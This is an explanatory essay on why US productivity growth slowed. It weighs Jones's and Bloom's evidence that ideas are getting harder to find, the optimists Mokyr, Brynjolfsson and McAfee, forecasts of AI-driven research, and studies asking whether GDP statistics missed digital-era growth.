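growth of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Romer's original model β is zero, so 20 times as many researchers should produce growth many times faster. The American record rules that out.

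When β is above zero, growth stays steady only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. With λ set to 1, researchers must increase β times as fast as technology improves. In the chip industry, research effort grew by 6.7 percent a year and transistor counts by 35 percent, so β is about 0.2. The other estimates are much higher:

| Field | β | Research effort needed for the same growth rate after productivity doubles |
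|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| Whole US economy | 3 | 8 times as much |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times as much |

Moore's law is the most famous example of ideas becoming more expensive, but it is the mildest when measured by how much research costs rise with each doubling. Chip research became so expensive because the industry achieved more than 20 doublings, though each raised the research bill by only about 15 percent.

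The share of people who do research cannot exceed 100 percent, so it must eventually level off. After that, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Jones's formula for long-run growth in income per person is γ × n, where n is population growth and γ combines λ, β and the importance of ideas in production. He uses a γ of one third and population growth of 1 percent, which gives income growth of about 0.3 percent a year.

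Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since the 1950s. Jones attributes 0.5 percentage points of that to rising education, 0.2 to a larger share of people working, 0.3 to better use of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, and 0.7 to a rising share of people in research. Only the remaining 0.3 came from population growth. All the other sources must eventually run out, and schooling has already leveled off. Jones calls these figures back-of-the-envelope, and the split between the rising research share and population growth depends on the value he chose for γ.

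### What slower population growth implies

Growth in the number of researchers has already slowed. American research employment rose by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018, and the rate in the OECD countries fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but Jones doubts that Chinese research should count in full, because some of it went into catching up with existing technology.

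The model cannot produce a drop as sudden as the productivity slowdown, although the dates seem to match. With β at 3 and λ at 1, a fall in the growth of research from 3.4 to 2.1 percent a year would eventually lower the growth of ideas from about 1.1 to 0.7 percent. By Jones's formula, half of that decline would take about 23 years, whereas American productivity growth fell by more than half within a few years of 2004. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas could explain why fast growth is hard to sustain in rich countries, but it does not explain why growth revived in 1995 or dropped a decade later.

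High-income countries averaged 1.7 births per woman in 2015–20, too few to keep their populations from shrinking without immigration. If the number of researchers falls steadily, the stock of ideas in Jones's model approaches a ceiling. For example, if the stock now grows by 1 percent a year, β is 3, and the number of researchers shrinks by 1 percent a year, the ceiling is 59 percent above the current level. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" scenario.

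The number of researchers could keep growing for a long time, because fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do research. Jones estimates that it could rise threefold or even sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop, which might add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over a century. Rich countries have unused talent too, since women were less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016.

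### Disputes over the measurement

Official figures miss much research. The trial and error involved in starting a company, for example, is rarely counted as R&D, and Jones concedes that the true share of effort going into research might not have risen at all. But undercounting affects the trend only if the share of research that goes unrecorded has changed. To cancel a 20-fold increase since the 1930s, unrecorded work would have to have been an enormous share of research then and a much smaller share now.

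Another objection is that the most talented people may enter research first. Each expansion would then bring in less able researchers, and average output would fall even if ideas were as easy to find as ever. Measuring research effort as spending divided by wages partly answers this objection if less able researchers earn less, because they then add less to the total. It helps less if firms pay everyone in a laboratory about the same.

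*Should-Read*, a note from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. This is a good question for chips, because going from 1 billion transistors to 2 billion adds far more of them than going from 1,000 to 2,000, and each researcher now adds many more transistors than in 1971. But the objection fails for the whole economy. Jones shows that when β is above 1, even improvements of a fixed absolute size are getting harder, and he estimates that β is 3.

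Measured research productivity also depends on whether the unit is a single product or the whole economy. In some growth models, research on each product stays equally effective, but the number of products rises, leaving fewer researchers for each. Total research can then rise without speeding up growth. Bloom and colleagues designed their case studies partly to test this, and found that research productivity fell within single lines such as chips and corn. This is strong evidence against these models, but technologies with decades of continuous data are mature, so their easy improvements are the most likely to have been made already. The economy-wide figures include new fields and still show a large decline, but they also reflect everything else that affects growth.

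### Ideas or markets

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) matched patents to nearly all American firms with employees and asked separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. In 1977–81, a firm's patents rose by 0.26 percent for each 1 percent increase in its accumulated R&D. By 2012–16 the figure was 0.48 percent. The result was similar for "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

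Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues found that, after allowing for growth in patents, firms grew more slowly than before. In a later version of the paper (2026), they report a fairly steady link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its labor productivity. They conclude that research works as well as it did, and that something else is slowing firms' growth.

A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk blames markets for the slowdown. If researchers developed better seeds but farmers never bought them, its writer argues, yields would stagnate and the method of Bloom and colleagues would count this as a failure of research. The essay cites Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity had grown as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share. It also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who attribute most of the decline in competition to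 lagging firms that no longer catch up with the leaders.

Slow adoption may well explain part of the decline for crops and for the whole economy. It is a poor explanation for Moore's law, which tracks the chips themselves, not how well buyers use them. The evidence on markets is also less settled than the essay suggests. Jones cites work by Mark Bils and colleagues, who found that American manufacturing had become worse at directing resources to productive firms, but thought measurement error might account for at least two thirds of the change. He also cites a model by Michael Peters and Conor Walsh in which slower population growth reduces the number of new firms and weakens competition. If they are right, the two explanations overlap.

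Patents are an imperfect measure of new ideas. Firms may patent smaller advances than they once did, or win approval more easily. Fort and colleagues adjust for changes that affect all firms alike, but the simple ratio of patents to R&D spending, which the *Asterisk* essay emphasizes, does not. When Fort and colleagues weighted patents by their effect on the owner's share price, the return to research fell. Even with a steady link between patent growth and productivity growth, firms might need ever more patents each year to sustain steady growth, much as Jones's model requires ever more researchers.

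*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, offers a way to reconcile the findings. Over time, firms got larger productivity gains from their own R&D, but new technology also became obsolete faster, apparently because rivals' inventions displaced it. Each firm can therefore earn a good return on its research while the economy as a whole gains much less.

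### When software does the research

Jones's equation gives a pessimistic forecast when R consists of people, whose numbers grow slowly. Software that could do research would remove that limit, since firms could run as many copies as they had computers for. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* connects this to the dispute over patents. If falling output per researcher is the main constraint, a vast supply of artificial researchers would relieve it. But if Fort and colleagues are right, the constraint is elsewhere, and more inventions may do little for growth.

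If Bloom and colleagues are right, a single large increase in research would have a limited effect. With Jones's γ of one third, a permanent tenfold increase would eventually raise income per person to about 2.2 times what it would otherwise be, and a thousandfold increase would raise it to ten times. Growth would jump at first, then fall back toward its old rate as new ideas became harder to find. Growth would stay high only if research effort kept rising quickly. If it rose by 30 percent a year indefinitely, the formula would give long-run growth of about 10 percent a year instead of 0.3 percent.

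New ideas could supply that increase by making computers cheaper and research software better. Growth then speeds up only if each advance adds more research capacity than is needed to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. With β at 3, a doubling of technology would have to increase research capacity more than eightfold, compared with only 15 percent in a field like chips. Both requirements would be higher if copies of the same program duplicate one another's work more than human scientists do.

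*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates this feedback in a model where machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth in the model accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite, but not until around 2060. The delay comes from "weak links", tasks that remain hard to automate and limit total output. In an example from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a researcher still has to decide which matrix to invert.

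Jones and Tonetti based their simulation on past automation, so it does not test automated research. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year. They call this measurement "heroic" and their numbers preliminary. Fort and colleagues' patent estimates end in 2016, before language models could contribute to research, so they do not show whether AI has made ideas easier to find.

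## The case for faster growth: Mokyr, Brynjolfsson and McAfee

Gordon thought the greatest inventions were past, and Bloom and colleagues found that each advance took more research than the one before. Mokyr, Brynjolfsson and McAfee still expected technology to keep transforming the economy. Mokyr, a colleague of Gordon's who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argued from the history of science that technology gives scientists better instruments, which lead to discoveries that improve technology. Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed to computers, whose power was doubling every couple of years, and to software, which firms can copy for almost nothing and combine in new ways.

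### How instruments advance science

Mokyr made his case in *Secular Stagnation? Not in Your Life*, a 2014 essay on the economics website VoxEU. Teulings and Baldwin (2014) included it in *Secular Stagnation*, a collection on the idea Summers had revived. Mokyr developed the argument in *The past and the future of innovation* (2018), which a history journal published alongside a paper by Gordon.

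Before about 1750, inventors rarely knew why their techniques worked. Mokyr describes a world of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy". People still improved their tools through luck or long practice, but each series of improvements petered out because nobody knew what else was worth trying. Growth became continuous only after inventors could draw on science.

Scientists in turn depended on equipment. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli invented the barometer and showed that the atmosphere exerts pressure. At about the same time, instrument makers perfected the vacuum pump. Engineers could then design an engine in which air pressure drives a piston into a vacuum, and Thomas Newcomen had one working by 1712. Steam engines also contributed to science. After watching one at work, Sadi Carnot published the 1824 essay that began thermodynamics.

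Mokyr gives many other examples. For decades after Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800, chemists used it mainly for research, and their discoveries led to the chemical industry. Better microscopes led to the germ theory of disease. X-ray crystallography revealed the structure of DNA and contributed to 29 other Nobel Prize-winning projects. The largest benefits often came in a field far from the original invention. Mokyr therefore suggests that computers may eventually raise productivity more through research than through their direct use in business, an effect that annual TFP growth cannot show in advance.

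These histories are convincing evidence that better instruments and better science reinforce each other, but weaker evidence about how quickly this happens. Mokyr chose successful cases, and even in one of these, 69 years passed between the barometer and Newcomen's engine.

### The new research tools

Mokyr singles out computers and lasers as the two research tools that differ most from those of the past. Scientists use computers to search enormous databases, find patterns that no person would notice, and simulate processes whose equations nobody can solve exactly. Chemists once found new materials by accident or trial and error, as William Perkin found aniline purple in 1856. They can now calculate many of a material's properties before making it. Lasers let scientists analyze the chemistry of a sample without preparing it first, or cut single cells out of tissue. Physicists have also used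 them to detect gravitational waves.

His most striking example is the cost of sequencing a genome, which fell from $95 million in 2001 to about $1,250 in 2015. That is a 76,000-fold drop, with the cost halving about every ten months. The number of transistors on a chip, if it doubled every two years, would have grown 128-fold in that time.

Laboratories acquired better tools, but Bloom and colleagues found that output per researcher fell in most of the fields they studied, so the tools were not enough to raise it. This does not refute Mokyr, because output per researcher might have fallen further without the tools, and he himself compares science to taller ladders for reaching higher fruit. But Jones estimated β from actual growth and research effort, so it already includes any help researchers got from better tools. A β of 3 for the American economy means that new ideas became harder to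 find even with that help.

Mokyr concedes that theory cannot settle whether this feedback will eventually run into diminishing returns. He found the evidence for diminishing returns unpersuasive, but he was writing two years before Bloom and colleagues published theirs. He worries more about institutions, especially corruption that frightens off investors. Even if institutions fail in some countries, he expects the best scientists to move to countries where they can work, and their ideas to spread from there.

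### Failed forecasts of stagnation

Economists have often predicted stagnation after a severe slump. Mokyr thinks they keep making the same mistake because they can list past inventions but cannot picture future ones. Galileo could not have foreseen the locomotive. An observer in 1775 could have said of British steam power what Gordon said of AI, that it was nothing new and had had little effect so far.

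Hansen is the best-known example. In slides for a 2015 talk, *Prospects for Growth in the Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson quoted Hansen's 1930s claim that the "great era of growth and expansion" was over, with small changes that made it sound current. Within ten years of his warning, the United States had begun a quarter-century of fast productivity growth.

The Italian economists Patrizio Pagano and Massimo Sbracia explain the error differently. According to Prospect's *Relax economic pessimists the sky will not fall*, they found that past forecasters went wrong more by underestimating the remaining benefits of existing inventions than by missing entirely new ones. This explanation is more damaging to Gordon because nobody can blame him for failing to predict an unknown invention, but his forecast depends on his judgment that computers had already delivered most of their benefits.

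Pessimists' past mistakes are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of stagnation, but they can't be used to predict when productivity growth will recover or how fast it will be. Optimists misjudge inventions too. In his VoxEU essay, Mokyr listed Airbnb, Uber and 3-D printing among the advances behind a technological tailwind "more like a tornado", but productivity growth stayed slow for the rest of the decade.

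### The second half of the chessboard

Brynjolfsson and McAfee made their argument in a short 2011 e-book, *Race Against the Machine*, and at greater length in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They agreed with Cowen that the typical American's income had stopped growing robustly, but they gave the opposite reason. They argued that technology was advancing too fast for many workers' skills, and the institutions meant to help them, to keep up. They called this a "Great Restructuring" rather than a Great Stagnation.

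To explain why computers had suddenly become so capable, Brynjolfsson and McAfee borrowed an old story from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The tenth square holds 512 grains. Halfway through the board, after 32 squares, the total is about 4.3 billion grains, roughly the harvest of one large field. The next square holds one grain more than the first 32 combined. By the 64th, the emperor owes 18 quintillion grains, a heap bigger than Mount Everest.

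The two economists then applied the chessboard comparison to computers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Anyone Immune* (2011) explains that they started counting in 1958, when the American government first used "information technology" as a category, and assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months. Thirty-two doublings take 48 years, so computers reached the second half of the board in 2006. Google's driverless car and IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, appeared soon afterwards.

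Each doubling adds as much computing power as all the earlier ones combined, so a task can be far out of reach and then possible a few years later. In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving in traffic as an example of something computers could not do. Brynjolfsson taught his students the same thing until he and McAfee rode along a California highway in a self-driving car.

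The midpoint of the board has no special significance, however. The quantity doubles on every square, and the date when the second half begins depends on the assumptions. If computing power doubles every two years instead, that date is 2022. The story explains well why people underestimate exponential growth, but it can't be used to predict which tasks computers will master next. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in 2012 that engineers had largely met the challenge of driving on busy roads. In 2018, Gordon pointed out that driverless cars still struggled with snow and unmarked lanes.

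### Free copies and new combinations

A firm can also copy digital goods such as songs, maps and programs perfectly for almost nothing and deliver them immediately, so a small team can serve hundreds of millions of people. Many of these goods are free to users, and Brynjolfsson estimated that GDP left out more than $300 billion a year of their value.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee also rejected the comparison of innovation to low-hanging fruit, because picking fruit leaves less for everyone else, while each new digital product gives other people something to build on. In a few weeks, one of Brynjolfsson's undergraduates wrote an application that eventually had 1.3 million users. He could do this because Facebook already existed, and its founders had built on the web, which ran on the internet.

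The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs, and two hundred can form 19,900. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that even if technology stopped advancing, people would never run out of ways to rearrange what they already had.

They are surely right about that, but someone still has to find the useful combinations. Martin Weitzman, whose 1998 model of recombination is a standard source for the idea, concluded that growth would eventually depend on how many combinations people could develop rather than on how many existed. Suppose 1,000 developers each try ten combinations a year and one in a hundred works. They produce 100 new ideas a year, whether a million or a trillion untried combinations remain. That is growth of 10 percent a year when the stock of ideas is 1,000, but only 1 percent when it has reached 10,000.

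Recombination therefore answers the fear that inventors will run out of ideas, but not Jones's argument that progress requires ever more researchers. In a review of this literature, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl say the pessimists replied mainly with evidence that growth in the leading economies had slowed, however many combinations were possible.

### The 2013 TED exchange

Gordon and Brynjolfsson both presented their cases at the TED conference in Long Beach, California, in February 2013. In *The death of innovation, the end of growth*, Gordon said that American income per person had grown by 2 percent a year from 1891 to 2007. He argued that four of his headwinds would reduce that to 0.8 percent for most people, even if future inventions were as important as those of the previous 150 years. "My prediction is we are not going to match them," he said of those earlier inventions, according to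 MacSurfer's *Your iPhone or Your Toilet* (2013).

Brynjolfsson began his reply, *The key to growth*, with the words "Growth is not dead." He said productivity was at an all-time high and had grown faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s. Neither fact is strong evidence against a slowdown. Productivity reaches a new high in most years, even when it grows slowly. The average for the 2000s hides the slowdown because it also includes the fast growth of 2000–05 and the recession-related jump in 2009 and 2010.

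Brynjolfsson had made a similar case against Cowen in a 2011 debate, stressing that capital per worker was growing strongly. Cowen replied that the Solow residual, another name for TFP, was growing more slowly. Econlib (2011) judged that both could be right, since capital per worker and TFP are separate sources of growth. But later Bureau of Labor Statistics accounts favor Cowen, because they show that capital deepening also weakened after 2005.

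After the talks in Long Beach, Gordon and Brynjolfsson debated on stage. Gordon asked whether one machine could ever match the variety of things a person does, such as flying from Boston to California to give a lecture. Brynjolfsson answered that machines were most useful when they solved problems differently from people. He described chess tournaments in which people working with computers beat a computer playing alone.

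Gordon ended by warning that robots would enrich their owners and replace workers. Mokyr later objected to this combination of fears. If machines replace workers on a large scale, the remaining workers produce more per hour, so productivity should rise quickly. The objection is strong, but it would not apply if the displaced workers moved into jobs that produce very little per hour.

MacSurfer reported that the organizers then asked for a show of hands, and the audience preferred indoor plumbing to the internet by 60 percent to 40. The choice was fairer than Gordon's usual one, which let people keep the internet of 2002, and the result was much closer. But an audience of technology enthusiasts was likely to favor the internet, and the vote was about the value of past inventions. When the organizers asked about the future, most people expected progress to accelerate.

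### What the optimists predicted

In Equitable Growth's *Thinking About Brynjolfsson and McAfee's Second Machine Age* (2014), DeLong summarized the disagreement over how quickly computers would take over tasks that need human perception and judgment. Gordon and Cowen expected this to be slow and difficult for at least two generations. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected it to happen fast and, in an interview for MIT's *The Second Machine Age*, predicted smart homes, autonomous vehicles, robots in hotels, and machines that would do creative work such as writing.

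| Forecaster | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2012 | Computers keep improving as fast as before | Until at least 2022 |
| Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2012 | The computer revolution has its full effect | Over several decades |
| Brynjolfsson, 2013 | Driverless cars are on the roads in large numbers | 2020 |
| McAfee, about 2014 | Machines free people everywhere from want and drudgery | Within their children's lifetimes |
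| Mokyr, 2018 | Technology changes life as much as it has since the Civil War | "Foreseeable future" |
| Mokyr, 2018 | Productivity growth recovers once firms have fully adopted AI and gene editing | None given |

The date for driverless cars was too early. The prediction about writing came true with language models, in far less than two generations. The forecasts about the economy are much harder to check, because none includes a growth rate and most have no firm date. Brynjolfsson gave a figure only later, when he made a bet with Gordon.

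Mokyr's forecast is especially hard to test. He thinks economists designed GDP for an economy of steel and wheat, and that technology may improve lives without raising it. He also expects inventors to spend much of their effort repairing the damage that earlier technology did. Suppose a power company replaces a coal plant that makes electricity for 15 cents a unit with a wind farm that makes it for 15.5 cents. Measured TFP falls by about 3 percent, even though the wind farm avoids the coal plant's damage to the climate. By this reasoning, innovation could be rapid while measured productivity growth stayed low, so slow growth in the 2010s could not have shown he was wrong.

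Neither argument by itself implies explosive growth. Mokyr called the interplay of science and technology self-reinforcing and apparently unbounded, but it had been at work since the eighteenth century, and American output per hour never grew by much more than 3 percent a year for long. With a fixed number of researchers, growth would keep accelerating only if each advance made the next one easier, so that β was below zero, and Mokyr offers no evidence for that. Even Gordon's reading of Mokyr's claim about the Civil War requires growth of only 6 percent a year, well below Nordhaus's 20 percent. Mokyr thought AI might become the world's most effective research assistant but perhaps never its best researcher, so he was not counting on automated scientists.

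The chessboard argument is about computers, which had doubled in power dozens of times while the economy went on growing at about 2 percent a year. Brynjolfsson showed his TED audience a chart of American GDP per person on a logarithmic scale, where constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, and said you could practically fit a ruler to it.

Growth accounting shows how both can happen. A technology adds to growth roughly its share of spending multiplied by its rate of improvement. Gordon estimates that spending on digital technology is about 7 percent of GDP. If that technology improved by 15 percent a year, it would add about 1 percentage point to annual growth. The contribution would stay at 1 point however many times computing power doubled, unless people spent a growing share of their income on digital technology. With the share fixed at 7 percent, growth of 20 percent a year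 would require digital technology to improve by more than 250 percent a year.

### Cheap computing and economic value

Pessimists accept that computing has become extraordinarily cheap but doubt that the savings are worth as much as they seem. "What is the value of Facebook?" Gordon asked at TED. Brynjolfsson, an optimist, said that a child's PlayStation was more powerful than a military supercomputer of 1996. His comparison shows how far the price of computing has fallen, but it also supports Gordon's doubt, because the child uses that power to play games.

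Mokyr cites a half-serious calculation by DeLong that an iPhone made with 1957 technology would have cost $150 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. The benefit of a cheaper product cannot exceed what buyers would have been willing to pay for it, which for a phone is a tiny fraction of $150 trillion. Most of a billionfold fall in price can therefore happen at prices no customer would have paid.

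Productivity growth was slow before 1995, fast until 2004 and slow again afterwards. Chips improved at much the same pace throughout, so better chips alone cannot explain the changes. If computing power alone determined how much value computers created, their contribution to growth should have been fairly steady, or should have risen as firms bought more of them.

The years of fast productivity growth are also evidence against the stronger claim that cheap computing has little economic value, because the gains came first from computer makers and then from retailers and wholesalers that reorganized their work around computers. Brynjolfsson later based his explanation of the slowdown on how long such reorganization takes.

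The value of computing can also rise in jumps, because many tasks are worth automating only when a machine can do the whole job. A truck that drives itself 95 percent of the time still needs a driver in the cab, so the owner saves almost no labor. If better software lets the truck travel alone, the owner saves the driver's entire wage. Computers could therefore improve for years with little effect on productivity and then have a large one. But the gain from driverless trucks is limited to what truck drivers earn plus whatever else the owner saves, such as the cost of leaving the truck idle while the driver sleeps. To raise growth across the whole economy, computers would have to become able to do the whole job in many occupations at about the same time.

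## Whether the statistics missed the growth

Mokyr and Brynjolfsson both thought that GDP left out much of what computers do for people. If it left out more after 2004 than before, part of the productivity slowdown was a measurement error. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, was the best-known supporter of this explanation. In a 2015 Wall Street Journal article, which DeLong (2016) excerpted in *Must-read*, Varian said that people failed to appreciate what was happening in Silicon Valley "because we don't have a good way to measure it". Nicholas Bloom of Stanford, who later co-wrote the study of research productivity, told the newspaper that people in the Valley felt they were living through a productivity explosion and that they, like Varian, blamed the poor figures on mismeasurement.

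### Photos, maps and phones

Varian (2017), in *Measurement Challenges in High Tech*, used photography as an example. People around the world took 80 billion photos in 2000, at about 50 cents each. In 2015 they took 1.6 trillion, and an extra photo cost nothing. People saved $40 billion even if the additional photos were worthless, and gained about $800 billion if each was worth 50 cents. GDP did not include this gain. It fell when phone makers added cameras and satellite navigation, because people stopped buying the separate devices.

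One way official figures can miss growth is by failing to adjust prices for improvements in quality. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If this year's phone costs the same as last year's but takes better pictures, the index should fall because buyers get more for their money. If it stays level, statisticians overstate inflation and understate growth. Varian said they made no quality adjustment for smartphones at all.

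The statistics can also miss growth when a product becomes free. GDP values goods and services at market prices, so a free service adds nothing directly to it, however much people use it. Advertisers pay for Google and Facebook, and the national accounts treat advertising as a business cost, as they have long done for broadcast television. Varian did not think counting these services through their advertising would change much, because American advertising has been about 1.3 percent of GDP for a century.

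Varian also saw a problem in how the national accounts treat trade. When Apple designs a phone in California and a factory in China assembles it, the accounts can count the phone's full wholesale value as an import, including the part that Americans created. He guessed that unrecorded American exports of smartphone software might be worth $200 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP.

### Constant and growing errors

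Official figures have always missed some improvements. To explain a slowdown, they must have missed more than before. Suppose measured productivity growth falls from 2.8 to 1.3 percent a year, as it did in Syverson's figures:

| Growth (percent a year) | 1995–2004 | 2005–15 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| True, if the error is 0.5 points in both periods | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
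| True, if the error grows from 0.5 to 2.0 points | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |

If the statistics understated annual productivity growth by the same amount in both periods, the size of the slowdown would be unchanged. Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the error increased, and to explain all of it, the error would have to be 1.5 percentage points larger in the second period.

The earlier measurement error was large. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) note that video recorders and mobile phones entered the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, by which time their prices had fallen by around 80 percent. In the 1990s, a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the index missed quality improvements in new goods worth at least 0.5 percent a year.

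In a comment published with that paper, Gordon argued that measurement error alone could not explain both slowdowns and the revival between them. An error of about 1.5 points would have had to appear in 1973, vanish in 1995 and reappear in 2004, even though statisticians had used much the same methods throughout. His argument rules out a general failure of the methods, but the same methods could become less accurate if the economy shifted toward products that are harder to measure.

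Jan Hatzius of the investment bank Goldman Sachs described such a shift in Brookings' conference transcript *Slow Growth in Productivity* (2016). Statisticians can measure a computer's speed and memory but have no comparable measure for software. According to the official price indexes, $100 spent on software bought about as much as it had 10 or 20 years earlier, which Hatzius found implausible. Software and digital products made up about 4 percent of business output. If their true prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than the official ones, the official figures understated annual growth by 0.2 percentage points, and a 10-point error would raise that to 0.4.

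Those estimates cover the whole measurement error, part of which already existed before 2004. Varian was also cautious about claiming an increase, and wrote in his slides that the measurement problem had "perhaps" become worse.

### How much output would have to be missing

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016; final version 2017), Syverson first estimated how much output was lost to the slowdown. Productivity in nonfarm business grew by 0.711 percent a quarter in 1995–2004 and by 0.330 percent a quarter afterwards. Over the 43 quarters to the autumn of 2015, the difference compounds to 17.8 percent of output. Syverson preferred a more cautious estimate of $2.7 trillion a year, or 15 percent of GDP, based on the whole economy. For measurement error to explain the entire slowdown, the average American in 2015 would have to have received $8,400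 a year in unrecorded benefits that did not exist in 2004.

He then considered which industries could have supplied them, taking a broad group that included electronics, software, telecommunications, film, broadcasting and computer services. These industries produced only 7.7 percent of GDP in 2004. Their inflation-adjusted output rose by about $545 billion over the next 11 years, so the unrecorded increase would have had to be five times as large. Their output per worker would then have risen by 363 percent. Makers of durable goods raised theirs by 83 percent in the 1995–2004 boom, when they were the fastest-improving major sector.

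Other industries might have contributed. Hatzius suggested health care, and noted that the economist Alan Blinder likes to ask audiences whether they would prefer today's health care at today's prices or 1975 care at 1975 prices. Most choose today's. If they are right, the whole rise in health care prices since 1975, about 5 percent a year, paid for better care that the statistics missed. Health care grew from 8 to 18 percent of GDP, so the missed growth would have risen from 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year. But that increase took four decades, and only a little more than 0.1 points of it would fall between the boom and the slowdown.

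Syverson also compared the 30 rich countries with suitable data. Productivity growth fell in 29 of them, from an average of 2.6 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.4 percent in 2005–14. If unmeasured digital goods were responsible, the apparent slowdown should be larger where people used more of them. But he found no relationship between the size of the slowdown and the share of homes with broadband in 2007. Countries with large digital industries did not slow significantly more either, and the weak pattern in that comparison came almost entirely from Ireland.

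The broadband comparison covers only 25 countries, so it cannot detect small effects. Its margin of error is consistent with a slowdown about 0.3 points larger in a country whose broadband share was 18 points higher, a typical difference in the sample. It also cannot detect an error that affected every country equally. But it is evidence against the idea that digital goods account for most of the slowdown.

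His last test concerned companies that pay staff to make things they give away. The wages would count as national income, but nobody would record a sale, so total income should exceed total spending. Income did exceed spending after 2004, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP a year. But the gap had opened in 1998, during the boom, and the extra income after 2004 went to profits rather than wages.

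### Computer prices before and after 2004

Byrne and colleagues found a large error in the price indexes. After 2010, the official index for personal computers fell no faster than the average price of a computer, which implied that computers had not improved at all in five years. The index for imported computers had fallen 14 points a year more slowly than the one for American-made computers. Yet imports' share of the market rose from 50 to 90 percent, which should not have happened if they were becoming steadily worse value, as the indexes implied.

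The researchers built corrected price indexes from studies of specific products. Official prices of computers and related equipment fell by 19 percent a year in 1995–2004 and 7 percent a year in 2004–14, while the corrected prices fell by 27 and 19 percent. The error grew from 8 to 12 percentage points a year, as Varian's argument requires.

But American factories were making far fewer of these products. Computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2014. GDP covers only what a country produces, so a better imported computer adds as much to the imports that statisticians subtract as it does to spending. An 8-point error on 2.9 percent of output hides about 0.23 points of growth, and a 12-point error on 0.5 percent hides 0.06. Byrne and colleagues did the full calculation for each period and then added more speculative corrections:

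| Growth of output per hour in business (percent a year) | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| With corrected prices for computers and communications equipment | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.96 |
| Also with corrected prices for software and specialized equipment | 3.64 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| Also counting more spending on training, design and reorganization as investment | 3.75 | 1.62 | 2.13 |

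The corrections raise every published growth rate, but by more in the boom, so the slowdown gets larger at each step. TFP changes less because better computers add to firms' capital as well as their output.

Some smaller corrections shrink the slowdown instead, by about 0.2 points in total. Statisticians missed much of the saving when firms switched to cheaper foreign suppliers around 2000, so they underestimated imports and overstated GDP growth by about 0.1 points a year. They later understated growth by missing some of the gains from fracking, online shopping and faster internet connections.

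Software is the weak point in this work. Hatzius objected that the researchers had assumed only small errors in software prices. They had also tested a larger error, with true software prices falling 5 percentage points a year faster than the official ones, but only after 2004. That added about 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth. They admit they are less confident in the price indexes than they were, because two thirds of spending on information technology now goes to software and specialized equipment, which are hard to measure.

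Productivity growth also slowed in industries with better statistics, including retailing, utilities and most of manufacturing. Martin Baily of the Brookings Institution had expected measurement errors to explain a significant part of the slowdown, and wrote that the paper had changed his mind.

### When new products replace old ones

Price indexes have another flaw, which affects far more than technology. Statisticians track the price of an item from month to month. When an item disappears because a rival has brought out something better, they usually assume its price would have changed like the prices of surviving items. The index therefore misses the improvement that drove the old product out.

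Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, use invented numbers to show how official statistics can miss growth. Suppose that 80 percent of products stay the same and rise in price by 4 percent. Another 10 percent improve so much that their quality-adjusted prices fall by 6 percent. The last 10 percent are replaced by rivals' products that are better by the same amount. True inflation is 2 percent. Statisticians who ignore the replaced products calculate inflation from the other 90 percent as (8/9 × 4) − (1/9 × 6), or 2.9 percent. If total spending grows by 4 percent, real output grows by 2 percent, but the official figure is 1.1 percent.

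To estimate the real error, they used employment records for private American businesses from 1983 to 2013. If new shops and factories offer better value than existing ones, they should take customers from them. The researchers therefore measured how fast the existing establishments lost their share of employment, and converted the loss into missing growth:

missing growth = (percentage fall in the survivors' share) ÷ (σ − 1)

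Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one product can replace another. With σ at 3, a 1 percent fall in the survivors' share implies 0.5 percent of missing growth. If σ is higher, customers switch for smaller gains, so the same fall implies less missing growth.

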